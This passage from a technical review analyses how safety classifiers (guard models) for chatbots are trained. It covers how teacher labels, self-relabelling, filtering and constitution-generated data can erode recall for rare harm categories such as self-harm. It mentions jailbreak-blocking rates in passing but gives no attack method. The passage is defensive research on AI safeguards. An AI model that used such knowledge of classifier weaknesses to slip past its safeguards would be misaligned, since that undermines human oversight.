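The average covers held-out labelled images of class *y*. With seven categories, a teacher that assigns the correct category a 90% probability on average gets a weight of 0.88, and one that assigns it 30% gets 0.18. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy on the ten hardest classes from 0.9% to 4.2% and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%. On a long-tailed ImageNet, accuracy on the 100 hardest classes stayed at 1.1%. The method replaces the teacher's influence with true labels, so a developer would need human labels for the categories that the teacher does worst on.

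#### Effects on balanced data

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained each model five times on balanced datasets and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed relative to the overall average. For one pair of networks on ImageNet, distillation significantly changed 77 of 1,000 classes at a temperature of 2 and 212 at a temperature of 6, compared with the same student trained without a teacher. Over a similar temperature range, the student and teacher differed on fewer classes as the temperature rose, which suggests that higher temperatures make the student copy the teacher more closely.

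At the 5% significance level used for each class, about 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would look affected by chance alone. The ImageNet counts are well above that at higher temperatures. On CIFAR-100, the comparison with undistilled students found between four and nine affected classes, close to the five expected by chance. These counts also include classes that improved.

The tests on social groups included HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Raising the temperature generally made the student treat groups more equally, and at high temperatures it could be fairer than its teacher, though the trend did not hold at 20 and above. This is some evidence from harmful text in favour of soft labels, but treating social groups equally doesn't guarantee good recall for a rare kind of harm.

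### Bias between and within groups of classes

Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, shows that a biased teacher affects rare classes in two ways. Kim divides the classes into a head group with many examples, a medium group and a tail group with few. The distillation loss then splits exactly into two parts:

KL(*P*ᵀ ‖ *P*ˢ) + Σ_G *P*ᵀ(G) × KL(*q*ᵀ_G ‖ *q*ˢ_G)

*P*ᵀ(G) is the total probability that the teacher assigns to group G, and *q*ᵀ_G is how it divides that probability among the classes in the group. The superscript S marks the student's versions, and KL again measures the gap between teacher and student.

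In a system where fraud is in the head group and self-harm and child safety are tail categories, the teacher might give the tail group 20% on a self-harm prompt. The between-group part then trains the student to match that figure. The within-group part teaches the student to tell self-harm from child safety, but its weight is also only 20%. The student therefore learns that the prompt probably isn't a rare harm and learns little about which rare harm it could be.

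On CIFAR-100, Kim found that a teacher trained on balanced data assigned 35% of its total probability in a batch to the head group and 32% to the tail, while one trained on long-tailed data assigned 44% and 26%. If the long-tailed batch contained more images from common classes, part of that gap would reflect the images in the batch rather than bias.

The effect of ordinary distillation on tail classes varied. Kim reports 18 comparisons between a student trained alone and a distilled one, on long-tailed versions of ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet. Distillation raised overall accuracy in all 18 but lowered tail accuracy in six. All six drops were on TinyImageNet, and they became more common as the imbalance grew, occurring in one of four pairs of networks when the largest class was 10 times the size of the smallest, two of four at 20 times, and three of four at 100 times. Rarity seems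 to raise the risk that distillation will lower a class's accuracy, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

Kim rescales the teacher's probabilities so that each group gets an equal total over a batch, and gives the within-group lessons equal weight. For one pair of networks on long-tailed CIFAR-100, this raised tail accuracy from 36.8% with ordinary distillation to 49.7%, above the teacher's own 39.2%. Equal weighting of the within-group lessons alone raised tail accuracy in all six pairs tested. Rescaling between groups, with no within-group lessons, lowered it in five of the six. A student therefore needs to learn what distinguishes the rare classes from one another, not only that they should appear more often. The test images were evenly divided among classes, which favours a method that equalises the groups. Real prompts aren't evenly divided, so the same correction could produce many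 false alarms.

### Llama Guard 3 and its students

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted guard models that run without a graphics card. They tested the students on 6,361 prompts that the teacher, Llama Guard 3, had never labelled: 5,761 harmful ones from existing benchmarks and 600 harmless ones. Because the test labels don't come from the teacher, the test can detect mistakes that the students learned from it. The researchers converted each benchmark's categories to their own seven but didn't check the conversion against human judgement.

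#### Merging categories before labelling

Some rare harms lost their own categories before the teacher model processed any prompts. The researchers started from AILuminate, a public standard with 12 hazards, and grouped them into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few public examples. They put child sexual abuse material in a general sexual-content category, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in with violent crime. They also combined defamation with hate speech, and privacy with intellectual property, but kept self-harm separate.

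Merging gives each category more examples, but it also hides failures. If a merged category has 950 prompts about adult sexual content and 50 about child abuse, a classifier that misses all 50 can still have 95% recall. Llama Guard 3 output its own, finer codes, which a program then converted to the seven categories. A developer who keeps those codes can undo the merge in the data, but a student model with seven outputs can't distinguish the merged harms.

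#### The teacher's labels

The researchers chose the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 after comparing several candidates. It had the highest macro-F1, 0.517, and it labeled self-harm and sensitive information, which the 1-billion-parameter version had mostly failed to do. In the final results, the larger model's macro-F1 ranges from 0.545 to 0.588 on three sets of harmful prompts. The smaller model's F1 for self-harm on those prompts is 0.616, so it did use that label in testing despite mostly failing to use it earlier.

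The students trained on hard labels, which don't record the teacher's uncertainty. Nearly every label also contained only one category. In the data with licences that allow commercial use, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe prompts had two categories, so the students had almost no examples of overlapping harms.

The researchers could spot some of the teacher's errors because they knew what certain datasets contained. Besides missing personal data, the teacher marked about 240 prompts as safe in two collections that contained only harmful requests. The researchers found a category for about 150 of them, mostly by using the smaller Llama Guard, and dropped the other 90. This kept false "safe" labels out of the training data but also removed some of the prompts that the teacher was worst at classifying. The researchers could not check most of the corpus this way.

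#### Scores by category

The table gives F1 on the 1,176 test prompts that follow the AILuminate standard. The Qwen2.5 student has 500 million parameters, and DistilBERT, a text classifier, has 66 million.

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen2.5 student | DistilBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
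| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |
| Macro-F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.500 |

Self-harm was the rarest harm category in the training data, but DistilBERT lost only 0.013 on it, less than on any other category. The Qwen2.5 student lost 0.142, its largest drop. The Qwen2.5 student writes its classification as text instead of scoring seven separate outputs, so the extra weight the researchers gave rare categories may have worked differently. The test had 100 self-harm prompts, so small differences could be due to chance.

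Harmful advice is a clearer example of how students can learn a teacher's errors. Across the full test set, the teacher and the students all had a recall of about 14% for this category. If the teacher did equally badly on the training prompts, it gave about 86% of the harmful advice examples another label, usually "safe" or "illicit acts", and the students were trained on those labels.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, since models of very different sizes all failed on it. But the students' failures aren't independent evidence, because they all learned from one teacher. The definition probably did matter, because the researchers had extended the category beyond AILuminate's "specialised advice" to include other harm presented as advice. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, answered in its own codes, which didn't cover the extension, so it could hardly have labelled those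 prompts as intended.

A student can still catch more harmful prompts than its teacher. When any harm category counted as a block, DistilBERT blocked 77.1% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 blocked 73.6%. DistilBERT also blocked 10.3% of harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 4.8%, so at least part of its higher recall came from a greater tendency to label prompts harmful.

#### Why rebalancing mattered

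The researchers call per-class rebalancing the only decisive part of their training method. They multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. For self-harm, with about 1,300 prompts among 97,000, the multiplier is about 8.6.

This weight changes when the student uses the label. Suppose *q* is the true probability, given the wording, that the teacher labelled a prompt as self-harm, and *w* is the weight. The loss is lowest when the student's output is:

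*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

The output passes the usual 50% threshold when *q* is greater than 1 / (1 + *w*), which is about 10% here. Without the weight, *q* would have to be above 50%. A prompt with a 20% chance of the self-harm label gets an output of 68%, so the student marks it as self-harm.

The ablation, which removed one ingredient at a time from the smallest network, fits this explanation. Without the weights, self-harm F1 fell by about two thirds and macro-F1 fell from 0.422 to 0.251. The share of harmful prompts that the model blocked fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. Lowering the unweighted model's thresholds might have recovered much of the loss without retraining, but the researchers kept every threshold at 50%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the weights helped the model learn better or just made it more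 likely to assign rare labels.

The other changes had effects too small to interpret. Removing the corrections to the teacher's labels raised self-harm F1 by 0.049, and adding about 22,000 prompts with non-commercial licences raised it by 0.071. The same kind of network had a macro-F1 of 0.451 in the main comparison and 0.422 in the ablation, which gives an idea of the noise. Rebalancing clearly helped the student use the self-harm labels it had, but it couldn't add labels the teacher had missed.

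### GLiGuard's category labels

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model of the same name with 0.3 billion parameters. They took the safe and unsafe labels from WildGuardMix's training set, then had GPT-4.1 assign each unsafe item one of 14 harm categories, including self-harm and "other". They automatically assigned safe items the category "benign".

Telling GPT-4.1 that an item was unsafe kept it from defaulting to "safe", the most common error among da Cruz Filho and colleagues' models. But if WildGuardMix had wrongly marked a self-harm prompt as safe, GPT-4.1 was never given it, and GLiGuard learned that the prompt was benign in both respects. Zaratiana and colleagues describe the safety labels as human annotations, but most came from GPT-4 or from the method used to generate the prompts. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with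 human votes on whether a response was harmful 82% of the time, ten percentage points less often than for prompts.

Zaratiana and colleagues call GPT-4.1's labels "weakly supervised" and do not report checking them by category. Their nine benchmarks test only whether GLiGuard can separate safe text from harmful text. Its average F1 was 87.7% on prompts and 82.7% on responses, close to those of much larger guard models. These scores would be the same if GLiGuard labelled every self-harm prompt as fraud. A rough check of the labels by category was possible because Rao and colleagues had generated many of the harmful prompts from a list of 13 kinds of harm, some of which overlap with GLiGuard's categories.

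One experiment shows that the category labels carry some useful information. Zaratiana and colleagues marked a prompt as unsafe if either the safety output or the category output indicated harm. Compared with using the safety output alone, this raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, which are both sets of plainly harmful requests. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The category output could therefore catch harm that the safety output missed, whether or not it chose the right category.

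In their manual review of errors, every missed case they examined from OpenAI's benchmark was a first-person account of an injury or self-harm. They consider "safe" a reasonable label for many of these, because the writers describe something that happened to them and don't ask for harmful instructions. A developer who wants to direct people to help after they disclose self-harm would count some of these cases as failures.

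## Guard models that relabel their own training data

A developer can use a newly trained guard model to correct the labels in its training data, then train the next model on the corrected labels. The Qwen Team did this for Qwen3Guard, and its overall scores rose slightly. The published results don't show whether rare harms gained or lost labels.

### How Qwen3Guard got its labels

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a dataset of more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, some written by people and others by language models. The team collected seed prompts for each harm category and had language models write more like them. It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to react to the word "make".

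The labelling had four steps:

1. Several Qwen models judged how safe each item was, and a vote combined their answers. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a validation set labelled by people.
2. The same models named a harm category, and the team kept the most frequent answer.
3. The team split the data into two halves and trained two models on each half, one stricter than the other. Each pair relabelled the half it hadn't seen. Items on which the pair disagreed became "controversial", a new level between safe and unsafe.
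4. The team split the data again, and models trained on one half revised the labels of the other, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher.

The human labels in this process mark safety levels. The team used them to check the first vote and to adjust the strict and lenient models, but it describes no similar check on the category labels before training. If the Qwen models tended to put one kind of harm in the wrong category, the later steps started from those wrong labels.

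### What swapping halves can correct

A model trained on a wrong label may memorise it and repeat it when relabelling the same item. Training on one half of the data and relabelling the other, then swapping the halves, prevents this. The model has to label each item from what it learned about similar ones, so relabelling usually corrects an isolated mistake.

A mistake that is common in both halves does survive. Suppose the first labeller finds 70% of the self-harm prompts and its misses are spread evenly between the halves. The table shows the result if each new model can recognise the different kinds of prompt and gives each kind its most common label.

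| Which self-harm prompts the first labeller missed | Recall before the swap | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| A random 30% of all of them | 70% | 100% |
| Every prompt of one kind, which makes up 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% of the oblique prompts, which make up half | 70% | 50% |

In the last case, as in distillation, the 40% of oblique prompts that had the right label lose it.

Splitting also halves the number of examples each model learns from. This matters little for a common category, but if a category has 200 items, each model gets about 100, and some unusual ways of expressing that harm may appear in only one half.

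### Label shares and borderline prompts

In preliminary experiments, the Qwen Team compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items with one that had twice as many safe items as unsafe ones. Training on the second set made the model more permissive, and some borderline test items changed from unsafe to safe. The team gives no figures, but probability theory predicts a shift in this direction. If a prompt is 60% likely to be unsafe when the two classes are equally common, the odds that it is unsafe are 1.5 to one. Doubling the number of safe items halves those odds to 0.75 to one, a probability of about 43%, so "safe" becomes the more likely label.

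This experiment provides direct evidence for one step in majority-category drift, because it shows that the mix of labels changes a guard model's later decisions. Mislabelling a third of the unsafe items as safe would turn an even split into two safe items for every unsafe one. However, the experiment tested only this step, and it varied the mix of examples instead of introducing wrong labels.

Ming and colleagues report consistent results from updating the Sangfor guard model. They kept every new example that was difficult for the old model and varied how many easy ones they added. For gambling requests, a mix with more easy harmful examples and fewer easy harmless ones raised the false-alarm rate from 1.5% to 8.0%. For role-play jailbreaks, a mix with more easy harmless examples and fewer easy harmful ones lowered recall from 97.7% to 95.3%. The mixes being compared also differed slightly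 in size, by 240 examples in one comparison and 133 in the other.

The Qwen Team's description of its strict and lenient models seems to contradict its own earlier finding. The team writes that the strict models trained on extra safe items and tended to answer "unsafe", while the lenient ones trained on extra unsafe items and tended to answer "safe". Based on that finding, each should have leaned the other way. The most likely explanation is that the description swaps the two training recipes. A swap wouldn't change which items were labeled controversial, since that depended only on whether the two models disagreed, but anyone copying the method would need to know which version is right.

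Relabelling can change the share of safe items. For *Protect* (2025), a guardrail for business uses of language models, a teacher model changed about 21% of the original safety labels in one pass. Most of the changes removed a "Failed" label from items that the developers considered false positives. These changes gave the next model cleaner training data, unless the teacher also marked some real violations as safe, in which case the model learned from those errors and from a larger share of passing items.

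### Category accuracy in Qwen3Guard

The Qwen Team tested the finished 4-billion-parameter model by category. It took unsafe prompts and responses from three public datasets, had people label the kind of harm, and published confusion matrices. It describes the results as strong for most categories except copyright violation, and attributes the weaker copyright results to the category's rarity. That is plausible, but the first vote could also have mislabelled copyright items, or the category's definition could be hard to apply.

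Comparing the category results before and after the last swap would help separate these causes, but the team's comparison covers only whether an item is unsafe. The last swap raised average F1 by about half a point on both prompts and responses when controversial items counted as unsafe, and by 1.1 points on prompts and 0.8 on responses when they counted as safe. Like GLiGuard's scores, these results can't show whether items moved from one harm category to another.

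Models can also give the controversial label to many items from one category. On a Chinese test set about politically sensitive topics, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 88.6% on prompts when controversial items counted as unsafe and 72.3% when they counted as safe. Counting them as safe can only reduce the number of prompts marked unsafe, so the drop means the model had labeled many harmful political prompts controversial. A developer who reduced these labels to "safe" and "unsafe" for another round of training could lose much of the category from the unsafe examples by counting controversial items as safe.

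The team did use the finished model to label data for a second one, Stream Qwen3Guard, which checks a chatbot's response as the chatbot writes it. To find where a response became unsafe, the team cut it off after each token and had language models write several continuations. The team marked the earliest point at which the first guard model classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, provided that another Qwen model also classified the text so far as unsafe. The team kept the response's earlier label for the text from that point on and labelled the text before it safe, so this step couldn't move an item from one harm category to another. But Stream Qwen3Guard learned categories only from items labelled unsafe or controversial, so it couldn't learn the self-harm category from a self-harm prompt that an earlier step had labelled safe.

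### Semi-supervised training on safety data

In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) let a classifier built on DeBERTa, a text model with about 180 million parameters, label most of its own training data. They used about 77,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, kept the original labels for either 200 or 2,000 of them, and treated the rest as unlabelled.

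The researchers got their best results on WildGuardMix with MultiMatch, a method related to FixMatch in which one model has three output layers and each learns from labels produced by the other two. This resembles the swap in Qwen3Guard, except that the three layers share most of the network and the same human labels, so they are likely to share mistakes too. The method also needs altered copies of each text, which the researchers made by having two language models without safety training replace the harmful phrases with others that kept the same intent.

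The table gives F1 for harmful prompts, averaged over three choices of labelled examples.

| Test set | 200 labels alone | 200 labels with MultiMatch | 2,000 labels alone | 2,000 labels with MultiMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.659 | 0.585 |

With 2,000 labels, the model came close to the 0.870 that DeBERTa reached with all of the original labels. On OpenAI's set, though, F1 fell by more than seven points. All six combinations of training method and paraphrasing technique, not just those using MultiMatch, did worse on that set than training on the 2,000 labels alone.

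Dinută and colleagues suggest that the classifier was too small to generalise well and that the unlabelled prompts, which came from the same dataset as the labelled ones, were too uniform. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned WildGuardMix's definition of harm more thoroughly, and OpenAI's definition differs. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard, a guard model trained on WildGuardMix, was too restrictive on OpenAI's set. Testing the fully supervised DeBERTa on that set would help decide between these explanations, but Dinută and colleagues report its score only on WildGuardMix.

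The experiment shows that a model's own labels can improve its score on familiar data while lowering it on other data. A developer who tests only on the source dataset would miss the drop. The experiment can't show majority-category drift between kinds of harm, because the only labels were "harmful" and "harmless". The labelled examples were also split equally between the two, so the classifier didn't start with a minority category.

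#### Earlier work on hate speech

Researchers tried repeated self-labelling on offensive language before they tried it on chatbot prompts. In *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023) trained a model on human labels and then three successors, each on those labels plus its predecessor's labels for a pool of about 365,000 tweets. They discarded labels with less than 80% confidence. Macro-F1 rose by up to 1.5 points on each of two datasets, one of tweets and one of conversations with chatbots.

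A severe loss in the smaller, offensive class would probably have lowered macro-F1. But Leite and colleagues also discarded surplus labels in every round to keep the two classes the same size, which removed one of the ways drift could grow.

Self-labelling can also add too many items to a minority category. *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) accepted a model's labels only at extreme scores, such as above 0.995 for hateful and below 0.005 for harmless. Adding these memes to the training data didn't improve the classifier. When the researchers reviewed 822 memes that the model had labelled hateful, they thought only 282 might be labelled correctly, a precision of about 34%.

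### Filtering a corpus again and again

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes a related loop for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. A developer would train a model on the full corpus and have it score each document against written rules, then remove the documents that score as harmful, train a new model on the rest, and repeat. Developers have already filtered pretraining data once with good results, but the case for repetition is theoretical. Young ran no experiments and asks groups with more computing power to run them.

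The first theorem is that the process must eventually stop, because each round only removes documents and their number is finite. It stops at a "self-consistent" corpus, in which the model trained on the documents accepts all of them. This is true but gives little assurance of safety, because a model that accepts everything would stop the process in the first round and leave the corpus unchanged.

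Another result concerns speed. If each round removes a fraction *p* of the remaining harmful documents, the fraction left after *n* rounds is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.8, two rounds leave 4%. Young attributes this to a filter whose quality stays constant, but a constant filter wouldn't produce it. The documents left after the first round are the ones the filter missed, and the same filter would miss them again. The second round helps only if the new model catches documents that the old one missed. Young gives a more cautious example, where the first round removes 80% and the second removes half of the rest, leaving 10%. Young also acknowledges that filters could get worse if models need to see harmful text to recognise it.

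Even if the formula held, many documents about a rare harm could stay in the corpus. Suppose a corpus has 900 harmful documents about fraud and 100 about self-harm, and each round removes 80% of the fraud documents but only 20% of the self-harm documents. After three rounds, about 7 documents about fraud and 51 about self-harm remain, so self-harm has gone from 10% of the harmful documents to 88%. The cause is the same as in majority-category drift, low recall for a minority category, but here the missed items stay in the corpus instead of being labeled as another category.

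Young suggests having people read a random sample of the final corpus. This works well for common problems, but if those 51 documents were spread among a million, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 60% chance of containing none of them.

The proposal also includes a limit on how much useful text the filter could remove:

share of useful documents kept ≥ 1 − *S* × |*B*| / |*U*|

*S* is the share of harmful documents removed, |*U*| is the number of useful documents, and |*B*| is the number that are both useful and harmful, such as some chemistry texts. Young states this for any filtered corpus, but it needs two further assumptions: the filter never removes a useful document that is harmless, and it doesn't remove the mixed documents at a higher rate than other harmful ones. Without these assumptions, an empty corpus is a counterexample, since it keeps no useful documents however small |*B*|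 is. The first assumption matters for minority categories because a filter that confuses suicide prevention advice with encouragement of suicide could remove both.

### Experiments over several rounds

No published study appears to have repeatedly relabelled a safety dataset covering several harm categories and reported recall for each category after every round. The closest is probably *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a guard model for images. Its training set has nine categories of sensitive content and one safe category. About 62% of the roughly 525,000 images are sexual, and only 250 show self-harm.

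In each round, the researchers trained the guard model, used GPT-4o to update the written policy where the model's mistakes revealed a gap, and filtered the images. The guard model and three other models judged whether each image belonged in its assigned category, and images with a low weighted score were removed. In round *e*, the guard model's vote had this weight:

*w* × √*e*

The other three models shared the rest equally. If *w* were 0.3, the guard model's weight would rise from 0.3 in the first round to 0.52 in the third. If an image needed a score above 0.5 to stay in the training data, the guard model alone would decide which images stayed from the third round on. Xu and colleagues increased the weight because they expected the model to improve as the data got cleaner, but this also gives the model's biases more influence in each round.

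On a subset of the data, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.1% and then 80.1% over three rounds, and by the fourth round the filter was removing less than 1% of the images. The researchers report recall by category only for the finished model, which had been trained further on its mistakes. The table shows six of the ten categories.

| Category | Training images | Test images | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|
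| Sexual content | 324,322 | 86 | 73% |
| Violence | 3,781 | 118 | 89% |
| Hate | 3,255 | 72 | 57% |
| Crime | 1,351 | 31 | 71% |
| Animal cruelty | 369 | 26 | 100% |
| Self-harm | 250 | 15 | 80% |

The two rarest categories clearly survived, and the largest had lower recall than either. This counts against the idea that repeated filtering must erase rare harms. But self-harm had only 15 test images, so one mistake changes its recall by almost seven points. The test images also came from a collection in which four models had agreed on every category label, so kinds of self-harm those models couldn't recognise were probably missing from both training and testing.

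A separate set of images of hangings is a better check. The guard model labelled 82% of them as self-harm and marked 88% as unsafe, so it presumably put about 6% in another harm category and marked 12% as safe. Without the same figures for earlier rounds, it is unclear whether the filtering raised or lowered them. The loop also removed doubtful images instead of relabelling them, so it could shrink a category but couldn't move its images to a larger one.

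Ming and colleagues report results for each threat after every one of their six updates. F1 on gambling requests was 98.6% when the guard model first learned about them and 98.2% two updates later. For prompts disguised in classical Chinese, it was 96.7% after the first update and 96.2% after the sixth. Performance on the older threats held up well, but each new model trained from scratch on all of the accumulated data, and its predecessor didn't assign the labels. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when each version relabels that data.

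## Labels derived from a written constitution

Some developers base their labels on a constitution, a written set of rules that can stay the same when the model changes. A model can use the rules to label existing text, or it can write new text to fit a rule, in which case the developer knows the intended label in advance. Both methods depend on how the model interprets the rules, but only the second lets the developer decide how many examples of a rare harm to put in the data.

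### Judging responses under sampled principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harm without any human labels of harmfulness. The constitution had 16 short principles, many describing harm in general terms.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and trained a new model on these revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

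In the second stage, the new model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model received both responses and another randomly chosen principle, then answered a multiple-choice question about which response was less harmful. The researchers used the probabilities it gave the two options as soft labels. They combined these labels with 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, whose scores served as the reward for training the chatbot.

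Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, though they describe the comparison only qualitatively. In another version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered. Its reasoning usually settled on one response, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which made the chatbot's responses less extreme. The limit doesn't restore the lost uncertainty, because a close call and an obvious choice both end up at about 60%.

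These labels rank responses rather than name a harm, so they can't misclassify a self-harm prompt as fraud. A rare harm could still get less specific treatment. If only one of the 16 principles dealt with self-harm, a comparison would have a 6% chance of using it, and a prompt's four revisions would have a 23% chance of using it at least once. General principles might cover self-harm well enough, and changing the number of principles had no significant effect on average harmlessness scores, but a harm that few prompts concern has little effect on an average. A model had also written 77% of the prompts from a few examples, so any topic it rarely wrote about would have had few comparisons under any principle.

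### Generating text for each category

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a constitution to create training data for guard models at Anthropic. One version of the constitution, covering chemical weapons, listed harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote queries for these categories and then responses to them. Another model removed refusals, and the researchers added translated and paraphrased copies. In automated tests, the chatbot blocked 14% of attempts to get harmful information on its own and over 95% with the guard models.

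The label for a generated prompt comes from the instruction that produced it, so a developer who needs 500 self-harm prompts can ask for 500. With collected data, the number depends on what users wrote and how much of it the labeller recognised. If 50 of the 500 generated prompts turn out to be about ordinary sadness, the category's precision falls, but no real self-harm prompts have been mislabelled as fraud.

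A label derived from a constitution is valid only for that constitution. Sharma and colleagues' "harmless" categories included building a bomb and planning a school shooting, because their classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons. A developer who reused those labels for a general guard model would train it to treat serious violence as safe.

The harmless categories also helped the classifier detect harm. Adding examples generated from them improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included a fixed pool of benign text. Leaving out any one of the three groups (harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and everything else harmless) made the classifiers worse. By the same logic, a self-harm classifier probably needs examples of grief, recovery and prevention advice as well as more examples of self-harm.

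### How a category can narrow

A developer can set a quota of 500 self-harm prompts and still get variations on the same few requests. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples writes what its own safety training treats as unsafe, which may not match the developer's policy. The model also often writes harmless examples, and training on these as unsafe examples makes a model refuse too much.

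Even a well-chosen addition to training data can be narrow. *Baszta* (2026) is a Polish safety classifier. Its developers noticed that the prompts in one test set were commands, while most of their training data consisted of statements. They had a model write 340 crime prompts and 200 self-harm prompts as commands. This filled a gap in style, but the self-harm prompts don't add examples of people who hint at self-harm or describe it indirectly.

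*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, tries to prevent narrowing by dividing its constitution much more finely, into 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. The developers generate data and track coverage for each subcategory. They also imitate the style of real text, because prompts that a model writes freely tend to be clean and uniform. The dataset has about 1.26 million records, or roughly 430 per subcategory, but these include translations and other altered copies, so there are fewer distinct ideas. The smaller of the two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks. As with GLiGuard, the benchmarks test whether a prompt is harmful, and can't show whether the trained model still covers all 2,940 subcategories.

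#### Borderline cases

Sharma and colleagues advise against using "benign" examples that are close to harmful ones, because these often have the wrong label, so they left out one source of generated data for the chemical-weapons classifiers. This makes the labels more accurate but gives the classifier fewer of the hardest examples to learn from. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a much more advanced test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so limited ability explains at least part of the problem.

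HaloGuard's developers took the opposite approach and generated, for every harmful subcategory, harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For instance, the counterpart to a request for ways to hide self-harm from a doctor could be a doctor's question about how to recognise the signs. Like Qwen3Guard's paired prompts, these help only if the generator correctly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

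#### Filters and relabelling

A filter can bring back the problem that generation avoided. Suppose a developer generates 500 fraud prompts and 500 self-harm prompts, with half of each set oblique. A filtering model removes 1% of the fraud prompts and 60% of the oblique self-harm prompts because it misclassifies them as harmless. That leaves 495 fraud prompts and 350 self-harm prompts, of which 100 are oblique. The developer can restore the self-harm category to its intended size by generating more prompts until 500 pass the filter, but only about 143 of them will be oblique, down from 250.

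Generated prompts, unlike collected ones, have an intended category, which they keep even if the filter rejects them. The developer can therefore compare rejection rates across categories without human labels and notice, for example, that the filter rejects 30% of self-harm prompts but 1% of fraud prompts. A person would then need to read some of the rejected prompts to find out whether the filter or the generator was at fault. If the developer lets a model replace the intended labels, the model may relabel rejected self-harm prompts as "fraud" or "safe", which would hide the difference in rejection rates.

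### The newer Anthropic classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's next guard models on data from the same kind of pipeline, with a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These models judge a response together with the prompt that led to it. The public description of the data is incomplete, partly because Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of the original pipeline for security reasons.

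One component, a probe, did use labels from another model. The probe is a very small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal activations as input. To train it, the researchers replaced the hard labels from the generation pipeline with soft labels from a larger constitutional classifier. The probe could therefore inherit that classifier's mistakes, even where the original instruction had asked for harmful text.

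The researchers found that hard and soft labels gave similar performance. Bai and colleagues had found a large difference, but they were comparing pairs of responses, where neither may be clearly better. Text that a model has written to be harmful or harmless may leave less uncertainty for a soft label to record. The test covered about 7,000 exchanges about weapons and measured overall performance, so it can't rule out worse performance on one unusual kind of request.

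*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to permit more benign uses, generated new training data from it, and retrained the classifier. In tests, the number of biology questions diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

Anthropic intended this change, but someone who tracked only how often the classifier flagged biology could mistake the fall for drift. To distinguish a new definition from a change in the labeller, a developer would have to record which version of the constitution produced each label, then have the same model label the same items under the old and new versions.

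### Longer definitions and agreement between models

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tests whether more detailed rules make different models agree on labels. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wrote separate constitutions for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long. It explains what a conversation must contain to count as harassment, what to exclude, and how to decide difficult cases, with worked examples.

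Six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations, once with a paragraph-long definition and once with the full constitution. For each category, the researchers used 200 conversations that an existing system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as safe, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations two of the models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether the user intended harm.

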